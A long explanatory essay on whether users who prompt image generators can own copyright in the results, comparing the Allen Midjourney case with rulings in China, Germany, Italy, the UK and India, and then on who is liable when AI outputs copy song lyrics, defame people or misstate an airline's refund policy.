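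The bunnies and the hologram are better evidence than the pitchers because they show Midjourney failing to do what the user asked. A three-word prompt leaves almost everything unspecified, and Allen's prompts were probably more detailed. None of the examples shows how often Midjourney failed, or how much better a user might do after hundreds of attempts.

The Office also argues that any written description of such a complex picture will leave out important things. Allen has not claimed that he specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the lights, so Midjourney must have supplied them. This is the Office's strongest argument against a claim to the whole picture, since it rests on Allen's own account and not on a guess about his prompts.

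Allen may have contributed to the image Midjourney generated, and his lawyers argue that at least some of the work reflects his decisions. If a group of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets before a round window is an idea, the Copyright Office was entitled to ask him to exclude the whole generated image from his claim, but if it counts as expression, the Office should have asked him to exclude less. Copyright law has no exact test for separating ideas from expression, and a prompt can move from idea towards expression as its writer adds detail. Allen withheld his prompts, so it is impossible to tell how close they came to expression.

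### The camera

Allen's best precedent, which the Office also relies on, is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a case about Napoleon Sarony's photographic portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Supreme Court treated Sarony's choices in staging the portrait as giving visible form to a mental conception. The Court thought an earlier copyright law had probably left out photographs because they did not exist when Congress passed it. Allen argues that he used a newer machine to do what Sarony did, because he had a picture in mind and kept working until the machine gave it visible form.

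Allen also accuses the Office of a double standard. Photographers own pictures that depend partly on luck, and they may take hundreds to keep one. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) quotes his argument that courts have never denied photographers copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over the specific results. The Supreme Court also held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that even a slight amount of creativity is enough.

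Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025. Lee argues that copyright law has had to accommodate new technologies and new ways of creating to promote progress, and that the Office's refusal conflicts with the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions. On the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Lee also rejects the Office's attempt to separate repeated prompting from the later work of selecting and editing. An artist who studies four pictures, keeps what works and asks for something different is arguably prompting, selecting and editing at the same time.

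The Office agrees that using a machine does not disqualify an author, but replies that Sarony's choices were visible in the photograph. It cites *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, in which the appeals court that covers Colorado held in 2008 that a photograph is protected to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about matters such as pose and lighting. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, another court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the pose of a girl riding on her father's shoulders, their clothes or the church behind them. Like Allen, photographers may therefore own the copyright in only part of what their pictures show. *Feist* also established that effort does not earn a copyright, so the 114 hours do not by themselves earn one.

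This is a good answer to Allen's claim to the whole picture, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the rest of the law so readily treats photographers as authors. A tourist who holds up a phone in a busy street chooses little more than the direction and the moment, yet few people would doubt that the tourist is the photograph's author. The difference is that the tourist can see the street on the screen before pressing the button, whereas Allen saw each picture only after Midjourney had made it.

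Allen's other main comparison in the complaint weakens his case. He likens himself to a film director whose cameraman cannot or will not follow instructions, and notes that the record for retakes of a scene with dialogue is only 148. A director who needed 624 takes could hardly claim to have had firm control over the cameraman.

Allen makes two further arguments from the wording of the rules. The first relies on a phrase in the Copyright Act about works fixed "directly or with the aid of a machine or device", but in the full sentence those words concern how people perceive or reproduce an existing work, not how its author made it. The second argument is better. The Office's manual for examiners excludes works whose elements of authorship were "conceived and executed" by a machine, and Allen contends that both must be true, so the exclusion does not apply if a human conceived the work. The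 Office replies that an author must both conceive and execute the expression. The manual's sentence doesn't settle what happens when a person conceives a work and a machine executes it. *Andrien* suggests that the person can still be the author, but only if the execution is mechanical and adds nothing of substance.

### Adopting an accident

Allen argues that even if Midjourney produced features he did not plan, he could adopt them as his own. This argument comes from *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about mezzotint engravings of old paintings that were no longer in copyright. A federal appeals court held that the engravings differed enough from the paintings to have copyrights of their own. It added that the differences could be accidental. If an engraver's hand slipped because of bad eyesight or a clap of thunder, the engraver could adopt the result and copyright it.

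The Office replies that this remark was not necessary to the decision, so later courts don't have to follow it. The Office also reads the remark more narrowly than Allen does, as being about the engraver's own expression. Allen approved an image that something else had made, which the Office considers no different from approving another person's drawing. Allen concedes in his motion that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

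The narrower reading seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who treats control as the whole test. The startled engraver has no control over the slip but is still its author, because it came from the engraver's hand. In that example, authorship depends on where the expression came from, and control is only evidence of its origin. Origin and control are hard to separate for someone who works entirely through prompts. Such a user never touches the picture, so the clearest way to show that a feature came from the user is to show that the user specified it.

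### Does variation show a lack of control?

Allen and the U.S. Copyright Office also disagree about randomness. The Office argues that if the same prompt produces pictures with different compositions, lighting and colours, the person who wrote the prompt cannot have decided those things. It does not argue that randomness rules out copyright.

This argument is sound for a single prompt. Twelve potters given the words "celadon owl pitcher" would also make twelve different pitchers, and the person who supplied the words would not be the author of any of them. If the owls' eyes change colour while the prompt stays the same, something other than the prompt must have determined the colour.

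Although variation can show that a prompt left a feature open, a lack of variation can't show that the user chose it. The pitchers may look alike only because the user fixed the random seed, or because the model always draws a feature the same way. To find out whether users control the eyes, a tester would have to change that part of the prompt. If a request for amber eyes gives all twelve owls amber eyes, the user controls their colour, even if the pitchers differ in every other respect.

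Variation between the results of one prompt also reveals little about a process that used 624 prompts. Allen claims control over the whole process, and asserts in his complaint that if Midjourney had been trained on different data and had produced different pictures, he would have kept revising until he got the one he wanted. If he would end up with much the same picture each time he started again, the variation along the way hardly matters. But if he would have been just as happy to stop at a very different picture, then Midjourney largely determined which one he got.

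The evidence that Allen could have produced the same picture again is weak. His lawyer told the Office that he accepted the image because it attracted him and was similar to what he had intended, and many other pictures could have fit that description. In experiments by Vafa and colleagues, people with an exact target made only modest progress, but they had five attempts, while Allen had hundreds.

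The number of prompts is less informative than how each choice affected the next, because a person can steer much more by choosing at every step than by choosing once at the end. At four pictures a prompt, Midjourney made at least 2,496 pictures for Allen. Picking one favourite from that many conveys about as much information as answering eleven yes-or-no questions, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. Picking one of four conveys as much as answering two. If Allen had picked one in each of 624 rounds, and each choice had shaped the next four pictures, he could have conveyed up to 1,248 answers. Neither figure includes the information in the words of his prompts, and neither measures creativity.

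Allen used the variations feature, which works in this step-by-step way, at least once. The Office says the feature carries over the overall style and composition of the picture the user picked. That is hard to reconcile with its assertion that at each stage Allen could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again. The brief does not show how often he used the feature or which aspects of the final picture came from it.

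### Works the Office has registered

By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, limiting the claims to what people had contributed. The comic *Zarya of the Dawn* was an early example. Its author, Kristina Kashtanova, obtained a registration in September 2022, and the Office began proceedings to cancel it the next month, according to Managing IP's *Weekly take*. Kashtanova had made the pictures through trial and error with "hundreds or thousands" of prompts, but the new registration covered only the text and the arrangement. The Office accepted that changes to individual pictures could also qualify for protection.

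Allen complains that the Office also granted copyright to Colleen Hoffenbacker, who generated images with AI and then painted them by hand. He takes this to mean that AI art is acceptable only if the artist can reproduce it with a brush. But a painter's brushwork is human expression even when the design came from AI, so the registration is consistent with the refusal of Allen's claim as long as it protects what Hoffenbacker added in paint and not the AI-generated design.

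*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is closer to Allen's case. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, generated a picture and then repeatedly marked parts of it for the software to fill in again, a technique called inpainting. He chose which of the generated pieces to keep and where to put them. The Office registered the image in January 2025 for this selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material.

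The U.S. Copyright Office drew the same distinction in its report that month. It described how a Midjourney user can take a picture of a meadow with a trail, mark a region and change the prompt to put a stream there. The Office said that editing tools like this, unlike prompts alone, can let the user control which creative elements appear and where they go. Whether the result is original enough to protect depends on the case.

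Lee's objection to separating editing from prompting is strongest here. When a user marks a region and types "stream", the model determines what the stream looks like, but the user decides where it goes and what to keep around it, provided that the tool leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The Office can reasonably treat those decisions as human expression, though they may not provide much protection. Someone who copied Keirsey's whole image would copy his arrangement, while someone who took a single generated piece might copy nothing that he owns.

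### What the Colorado court could decide

Allen filed his final reply in February 2026, and the case was still pending on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared. No ruling seems to have followed by early December. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* predicts that the decision will be the first to address directly how much creative direction a human must give.

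The court could also decide the case on narrower grounds. It is reviewing a decision by a government agency, so it has to interpret the Copyright Act for itself but will normally accept the agency's findings of fact if there is substantial evidence for them. It might accept that Allen did not control Midjourney's image without deciding how much control other users have. It might also find only that the picture contained a significant amount of material that Allen did not create and should have excluded. The Office argues that if Allen wins, the court can only order it to reconsider his application, not to register the picture.

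A win for the U.S. Copyright Office would also leave the question unsettled for newer software. The Office says in footnote 7 of its brief that the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let people edit images through a series of ordinary requests. The Office sees no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. With the newer models, a user can keep a picture and ask for a red dress, then lower light, then one fewer singer. Even if the picture drifts over many edits, an artist who works this way has a better argument than Allen that the finished picture reflects a series of human choices. The Office's points about a 2022 program don't fully rebut that argument.

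## How do other countries test a user's control over a generated work?

Courts in China, Germany and Italy have ruled on claims like Allen's. They accept that a person can be the author of an AI-generated picture, but they have asked for different evidence. Some looked at what the user typed, one asked the user to make the picture again, and others wanted records from when the picture was made. In the United Kingdom and India, a person may not need to have controlled the picture's expression at all.

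### Prompts and settings

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man named Li was the author of a portrait of a young woman that he had generated with Stable Diffusion. According to China Justice Observer's *Landmark Ruling*, the court found that the process reflected his aesthetic choices and personal judgement. Li had posted the picture on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and sued a woman named Liu for using it without his watermark to illustrate a poem.

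The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) lists those choices in unusual detail because Li submitted a video of himself recreating the picture. He downloaded a model for realistic Asian faces and an add-on for women in traditional Chinese dress. His prompt included reddish-brown plaits, black eyes, film grain and evening light. He also entered a long negative prompt (a list of what the model should avoid), nearly all of it copied from an online forum. He then set the random seed to 2692150200 and generated a first picture.

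Li then set the strength of the add-on to 0.75, lowered the seed by one, and added nine terms to the prompt, including "cute", "cool pose" and "masterpiece". Liu used the fourth picture.

The added words are better evidence of control than the new seed. Neighbouring seeds give unrelated noise, so Li could not have known how the new one would change the picture. When Li added the words, everything else stayed the same, so the words must have caused the difference between the third picture and the fourth. But "masterpiece" doesn't specify anything that a picture should contain.

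Zhu Ge, one of the judges, told the Chinese news site Huanqiu that different people get different results by designing different prompts, and that this difference can reflect their original contribution. That is true only of differences caused by the prompts, and Li's picture also changed when he kept the same prompts and altered the seed. CIPLawyer (2024) criticises the court for not reasoning closely enough about how generative models produce their outputs. Neither side appealed the ruling.

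Lin, a designer in Shanghai, had a stronger claim to a picture of half a heart floating on a river, with its reflection completing the shape. He told the court in Changshu that he had changed his keywords dozens of times to adjust the size, number and lighting of the hearts. Huanqiu's *AI生成作品究竟有没有著作权?* reports that the heart still wasn't right, so he edited it in Photoshop and put it back into the AI tool for more rounds. The court ruled for him and announced the case in March 2025. Lin could point to particular faults he had noticed and corrected, which is much better evidence that he specified the picture's details than a list of adjectives praising the image.

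### How much a prompt leaves open

Under European Union law, a work is original if it reflects its author's personality by expressing free and creative choices. It isn't original if technical requirements or other constraints left no room for such choices. In February 2026, the Munich local court applied this test to three logos that one person had made with AI and an acquaintance had copied onto his own website.

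AG München held in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) that prompting can make someone an author, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output and the whole object counts as that person's own original creation. The claimant has to prove this, and he did not do so for any of the three logos in the case.

In his first prompt, which was two lines long, he asked for a simple but unusual logo for a website of legal texts. The AI generated an image of a laptop with a book floating in front of it. His second prompt had 1,700 characters, but most of it described no particular picture. He asked for a design that was modern, minimal and "distinctly original", and suggested waves, rays or concentric circles. He named one shade of navy blue but left any other colours to the AI. The court saw no difference between this and a written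 commission to a human designer.

For the third logo, a handshake combined with a bell, the claimant picked one of four suggestions and revised it over several rounds. He compared himself to a sculptor who checks the stone after every cut. The court said that correcting the AI's obvious mistakes was craft rather than creative work, and that an instruction to make the bell "look more artistic" left the artistic decision to the AI.

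The court judged how specific each instruction was by how much it left open. This is a sensible measure, and it doesn't reward instructions just for being long. But the court was harsh in how it treated the claimant's specific choices. He had asked for a darker hand in a suit sleeve and a lighter hand without one, to represent diversity. The court treated such instructions as minor influences on features the AI had already generated, and his few real choices gained him nothing because they did not dominate the logo as a whole.

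Li would probably have lost in Munich, where the court asked what the chosen words had determined in the work. The Beijing court gave him credit for wording like "cute" and "cool pose", which is no more precise than "more artistic". Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* reports that the court recognised him as the author because he had chosen and arranged the prompts.

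### Fifteen minutes or 20,000 prompts

Italian Brainrot is a set of AI-generated creatures with mock-Italian names, such as a shark in trainers, that became popular with children around the world. Two creators and a French rights company asked a court in Genoa for an urgent order to stop a line of trading cards, figures and sticker albums. The court refused on 6 November 2026. The order was interim, and the claimants can still bring a full case, including a claim of unfair competition.

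Italy changed its copyright law in 2025 to say that works made with AI tools can be protected if they result from the author's own intellectual work. In one case, the claimants tried to show such work by submitting a reconstruction of the ChatGPT session behind their main character. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), a newsletter that relies on PPC Land's reading of the order, reports that the session contained six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the creator threw away. The session took about fourteen minutes, which the judge rounded to "only 15 minutes". The judge gave it some value as circumstantial evidence but did not accept it as a sign of authorship.

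The time spent is the weakest reason for that conclusion. A photographer can take a protected picture in a fraction of a second, and the Munich court considered time and diligence irrelevant. Six exact instructions might determine more of a character than a week of vague ones. The judge may have treated the time as a rough sign of how few decisions the creator could have made, but the wording of the six prompts would be better evidence.

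A large number of prompts is no more reliable as a test of control. In 2025 police in Chiba, near Tokyo, referred a man to prosecutors for copying an AI-generated picture whose maker had reportedly entered 20,000 prompts. The referral doesn't decide whether the picture had an author. In Australia, where copyright requires independent intellectual effort, a commentator in LSJ's *Who owns brainrot?* suggests that a single prompt may not be enough but that the skill and labour put into about 900 might be. That argument would have to rest mostly on the skill, because many attempts can bring a picture closer to a target even when nobody is directing the changes, as Vafa and colleagues' test of blind rewording showed.

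Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs sets out a better test in its 2024 guidance, which is not legally binding. The factors include how detailed the prompts are, how many attempts the user made and how the user selected among the results. The number of attempts does not count by itself, but it can count if the user checked each result and revised the prompt in response. The copyright claim is stronger when the prompts specify more of the creative expression. Picking a favourite result is not enough alone, as the Munich court also held. Copyright normally protects anything creative that a person adds to the output afterwards.

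### Making the picture again

Feng, a Chinese designer of children's furniture, used Midjourney to generate images of three translucent chairs shaped like butterflies. Hoping to attract a manufacturer, she posted the images with her prompt, which asked for a jelly texture and a cute pink butterfly. A company discussed a licence with her, but the talks failed. The company and its partners used her prompt to develop and sell their own butterfly chairs.

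Feng sued in Zhangjiagang, China, over AI-generated images of chairs. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* reports that the judge asked her to re-create the process in court, but the same prompts produced completely different chairs. The court refused protection in March 2025, and Feng lost her appeal. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), the court took the large differences between the old and new chairs as a sign that the designs did not express her own choices. It also wanted clear records of how she had refined the prompts, adjusted the settings or modified the first result, but she could not provide enough.

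The size of the differences shows that her prompt had left the shape of the chairs open. But requiring her to make the same picture twice tests repeatability, and few artists could pass that test. A painter can't repeat every brushstroke, and a street photographer can't bring back the crowd. With her original seed and the same version of Midjourney, Feng might have passed without having decided anything more about the chairs. Li could repeat his picture because he had kept the seed and all the other settings, which doesn't necessarily mean that he decided more of the design than Feng did.

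A case in Shanghai shows that successful reproduction can also be misleading evidence of control. A visual art company had written six sets of Midjourney prompts for jellyfish, koi and other natural subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026) reports that someone using another account entered the same prompts and got similar images. The company claimed copyright in the prompts themselves but lost because the court considered them abstract ideas and instructions, according to TechNode's *AI prompts found not copyrightable in a court case in China* (2025). The similar images don't undermine that ruling, because a model that has learned Mucha's style will draw much the same jellyfish for anyone who asks for one in that style.

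Technology's Legal Edge argues that the Chinese rulings on pictures are consistent, because Li and Lin refined their images over several rounds while Feng claimed the first results of a single prompt. That explains who won, but not why Li's few rounds were enough, given that in one of them he just changed the seed.

### Records of the process

A Beijing company used a picture of a crystal cat pendant in its advertising, and a content creator named Zhou claimed copyright in the picture. The company replied that it had worked on the prompts with him. Zhou had no records from the software, so he tried to re-create the process during the lawsuit. The Beijing Internet Court rejected this "after-the-fact simulation." The ruling stood after an appeal, and the court announced it in September 2025.

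The same court had accepted a re-creation from Li, who started with his prompts and settings and arrived at the disputed picture. Zhou instead started with the pendant picture, as China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains, and used a software feature that describes images in words. Anyone who had downloaded the picture could have done that. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* adds that the court found Zhou's re-creations inconsistent with the original process and hard to compare with it.

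Judge Wang Yanjie advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and records of what they selected and changed. Allen, who withheld his prompts, would have had little chance under this rule. The Genoa claimants had a similar problem, since they offered a reconstructed session, an unsigned list of characters and a description of their creative process that they could not prove. *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* (Coraggio, 2026) concludes that creators must now also be able to prove their authorship.

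Records cannot prove control that the user did not have. The Munich claimant produced all his prompts, and he lost because of what they showed. Requiring records also favours companies with orderly files over people who make a picture on a phone and never expect to go to court.

### Ownership without control over expression

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author. The law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author, and protection lasts 50 years. A user whose prompts were too vague for the Munich court might therefore still hold copyright in the picture in Britain.

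The Act doesn't settle who made the arrangements when a company builds the model and a customer types the prompt. In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), the High Court held that the designer of a pool video game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. Someone who writes a prompt for a picture has a better claim than the player did, but the developer has a claim too. Originality is also hard to apply, because British courts tie it to the author's own intellectual creation and these works by definition have no human author. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that proposed removing the provision unless there was evidence of its benefits.

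India has a similar rule, under which the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* there, this time naming another of his systems, DABUS, as its author. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the Copyright Office rejected the application in 2026 because Thaler would not change the named author. The Office considered Thaler to be the person who had caused the work to be created, and accepted that AI-generated works can be original.

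Thaler had said that DABUS made the picture without a prompt or any human intervention at the time. The registrar replied that Thaler had designed the system, chosen how to train it and supplied its inputs, and that the law recognises the "mastermind" behind a work. The registrar thus relied on a developer's control over the range of possible outputs, and didn't require Thaler to have decided anything about the particular picture. This reasoning is easy to apply only because Thaler did everything himself. With a commercial image generator, the developer designs and trains the system while the user supplies the prompt, so the registrar's reasons would apply to both of them.

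### Which tests can a claimant fake?

| Evidence | Sense of control it captures | How easily a claimant could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, such as hours or number of prompts | None directly | Very easily, because software can send prompts all night |
| Detail of the prompts | Specification, if the picture follows them | Easily, because a language model can write the detail |
| Reproduction on demand | Repeatability | With difficulty, unless the claimant has the original settings |
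| Records of the process | Specification and correction, if the records show them | Easily for notes the user keeps, less easily for the provider's logs |
| Having arranged or caused the work | Some predictability, at most | Seldom worth faking, because the standard is so low |

Detail is the most useful of these, but a court that reads only the prompt can't tell who thought of it. A user can type "a lighthouse" and have a chatbot expand it into 1,700 characters about the brickwork, the weather and the angle of the beam. Even if the picture follows every word, the user specified only a lighthouse. The Munich court also never had to check whether a precise prompt had produced the features it described, because it found the prompts too vague.

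Someone who can reproduce the disputed picture exactly almost certainly has the inputs that produced it. That would have helped to settle whether Zhou had generated the cat pendant, but a person can have the inputs without having made any creative choices in them, or can copy them from somebody else.

A court could learn more by combining the two. It could reproduce the picture from the recorded settings, then change one instruction at a time while keeping the seed fixed. For example, a tester might change only the instruction about the owl pitchers' eyes. Li's records would have allowed such a test. Many other users' pictures could not be tested this way because the provider has withdrawn the model or never let the user see the seed.

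## Who answers when an output infringes, defames or makes a promise?

People who want copyright in a picture made with AI try to show that they controlled the output. But when an output copies a song, accuses someone of a crime or offers an unauthorised refund, users and providers each have a reason to say that the other was in control. Courts often ask who determined the words or the music, though in contract cases they also ask what each side knew or expected.

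### Song lyrics on request

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of 'Atemlos'?" and then requested the chorus or the next verse. ChatGPT had replied with altered versions of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that users make the outputs, because their prompts produce them.

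In November 2025 the regional court in Munich held OpenAI responsible for outputs that reproduced song lyrics. According to the headnotes of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the company that runs the model normally has *Tatherrschaft*, a German criminal law term for control over the act. A user who provokes an output can take over that control, but not by asking a simple question. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court stressed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics and was responsible for their design and what they memorised. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the higher regional court.

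For part of the test, GEMA's lawyers set up custom versions of ChatGPT with the instruction that it was an expert who could reproduce all song lyrics correctly and completely. This instruction may have made copying more likely, but it contained no lyrics and the lawyers had switched off web search, so the words must have come from the model.

OpenAI's control was also incomplete. The court recorded that researchers had found no way to fully prevent models from repeating their training texts. It therefore held OpenAI responsible for texts that OpenAI had put into the model but could not reliably keep out of its outputs. GEMA also argued that OpenAI was responsible for the randomness in ChatGPT's replies because it had chosen to add random sampling. This is a good answer to a provider that blames chance, although choosing to sample randomly doesn't let the provider control any particular reply.

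The same court decided a harder case on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. According to LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno a song's complete original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", then picked the recordings that showed the copying most clearly. GEMA came much closer to provoking the output than in the earlier case. The court still ordered Suno to stop reproducing the music of all six songs in the case and held it liable for damages for four of them.

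The prompts didn't specify melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts produced 352 recordings. Picking one of them conveys about as much information as eight or nine yes-or-no answers, which is far too little to specify a tune, so the melody must have come from the model. But the number of attempts makes it hard to tell how often ordinary users would get the same result. If each recording had only a 1% chance of copying the tune, there would still be a 97% chance of at least one copy among the 352. GEMA maintained that the copying was consistent and that users commonly paste in original lyrics.

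### The user who presses the button

U.S. law gives providers a better argument. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) quotes a 1995 ruling that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation". The case concerned Netcom, an internet access company whose computers had automatically copied a subscriber's posts, as they did with every post. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Cablevision's remote video recorder. It held that the customer who chose a programme and pressed the button made the copy, even though the machine belonged to Cablevision.

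By that reasoning, someone who asks ChatGPT for the lyrics of a named song looks like the one who makes the copy. But Cablevision's machine held a recording only because a customer had ordered one, whereas OpenAI's model had memorised the lyrics before anyone asked. In a 2014 dissent, Justice Scalia distinguished a copy shop, where customers decide what to copy, from a video-on-demand service, which chooses its own catalogue. A language model falls between the two, because its developer chooses the training data but usually doesn't mean to offer it to customers.

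OpenAI emphasized the user's role in 2024, when it answered a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. It claimed that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its articles out of ChatGPT, and had fed in parts of those articles to do it. The second point is stronger, because a user who supplies the text has done some of the copying, while one who tries many times may only be finding something already in the model. In Cohen's extreme example, a user writes "print the following" and adds a copyrighted text. The model contributes nothing of its own, and the copying is clearly the user's fault.

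### A test for blameless users

Cohen, a computer scientist, proposes a way to separate these cases. U.S. law generally holds people liable for infringement even if they didn't know they were copying. Cohen considers this unjust when a user has no reliable way to check whether an output is a copy. The proposal is about who deserves protection, not who is liable under existing law.

Cohen defines the user as any procedure that starts with some outside knowledge, sends the AI model any number of prompts, receives only the replies, and produces a finished work. The user can therefore revise prompts and combine and edit results. Cohen then borrows the idea of a clean room from software engineering. In a clean room, a team that has never seen a rival's product builds a compatible one from a description of what it does, so any similarity between the two is not the result of copying.

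For a generative model, the clean room is a thought experiment in which the model is retrained without a copyrighted work c or anything derived from it, and the same user behaves in the same way. A user copies a work if their finished work is substantially similar to it. The user is β-blameless if, for every c and whatever outside knowledge the user has, the chance that they copy c in the clean room, or copy any other protected work that left no trace in the training data, is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a chance κ of copying any protected work with the actual model.

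The test divides responsibility for the Suno outputs sensibly. If Suno had never trained on "Forever Young", a user who pasted in the lyrics would still get a song with those lyrics, so the user is to blame for copying the words. But the user would almost certainly not get the original tune, so the tune was copied because of the training.

Cohen also proves that one kind of training gives such users a guarantee. Differentially private training adds noise, so that removing any one item from the data changes the chance of any result by at most a factor of eᵋ, plus a small amount δ. The data must also be "golden", meaning that no more than one item derives from any copyrighted work. Removing c then removes at most one item, which gives

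real(c) ≤ eᵋ × clean(c) + δ ≤ eᵋβ + δ

If the data draws on N copyrighted works, adding up the risks for all of them, plus β for works outside the data, gives a total risk of

κ = (eᵋN + 1)β + Nδ

In one of Cohen's examples, a person writing a wedding toast will accept a one-in-ten chance of copying something. With N at 200,000, ε at 5 and δ at zero, the formula requires a β of about one in 300 million. Cohen's text gives about one in a million, which is too lenient for these numbers. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee may only just cover the toast. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, since it counts the risk of copying works unrelated to the user's subject.

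An earlier mathematical standard, near access-freeness, compares the model's replies with those of a model that never had access to the work. Cohen proves that a model can meet this standard and still return an entire book to someone who describes only its ideas. For example, a user who asks for rhyming advice about getting through life could receive the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* without having done anything to provoke the copying.

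Cohen's guarantee has practical problems of its own. Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, and even users can't check whether they are blameless. Cohen therefore suggests deciding who pays without considering the user's conduct. The provider would pay if the copied work appears too often in its training data, which experts can examine. OpenAI would probably have to pay for famous lyrics, because they appear on many websites, and no court would need to decide whether a prompt was simple. But the provider could also have to pay when someone deliberately extracted a famous song.

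### False statements about people

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl had asked only for a summary, so it would be hard to argue that the accusation came from him. OpenAI nevertheless won in a Georgia court in May 2025.

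One reason was that Riehl didn't believe the accusation. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and within 90 minutes he had worked out that the claim was false. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it.

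Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

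OpenAI thus benefited from being able to predict that ChatGPT would make errors, because it could warn people. Letting a warning protect the company makes sense when the reader is as sceptical as Riehl, but it would be a poor general rule. If a warning were always enough, a company could sell a very unreliable chatbot at little legal risk, while people who ignored the warning repeated the chatbot's accusations. Eric Goldman's blog also points out that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

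A later case has gone against the provider at an early stage. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a claim by Starbuck, an activist who alleges that Google's AI tools produced false accusations that he had committed crimes including sexual assault and stalking. The court has not found Google liable. In deciding whether to dismiss the claim, it had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations, and under Delaware law it had to let the claim proceed if he could possibly succeed.

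Google relied on *Walters*, but the Delaware court said that *Walters* was decided after the parties had gathered evidence about what the reader knew and which warnings he had seen. It left the question of Google's own warnings for later. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced one especially damaging output, in which its AI supposedly admitted to a deliberate bias against Starbuck. The court declined to assume this without evidence.

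Starbuck's best argument is that he had told Google about the problem. Its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements in the lawsuit. A company that knows its model keeps generating accusations against a named man can try to block them, much as Aesthetify filtered out its chatbot's false claim. The letters' contents are not yet in evidence. Other parts of the case are weaker. The allegation that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him relies on a number from Google's AI, which he says makes things up.

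In the German case about false AI Overviews, the affected publishers had also complained to Google first, sending a lawyer's letter and an email on 2 February 2026 and later using its online form, according to PPC Land. Vetrugno notes that the overview read as complete in itself and carried no visible warning, unlike ChatGPT in *Walters*. The publishers also wanted a court order making Google stop, which in German law doesn't require proof of negligence, while Walters had to prove fault.

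Online service providers in the United States may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for other people's content, such as a user's post. It does not protect a company that helped create even part of the content, so the defence is doubtful when the company's own model generated the false statement. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports that in *Bouck*, a court let claims against a social media platform proceed on the theory that its generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content.

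### Promises and prices

A chatbot can also make up a company's terms of business. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's website with the actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. When Moffatt claimed the discount, Air Canada refused to pay it.

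British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024 and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Air Canada had denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that argument, saying that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

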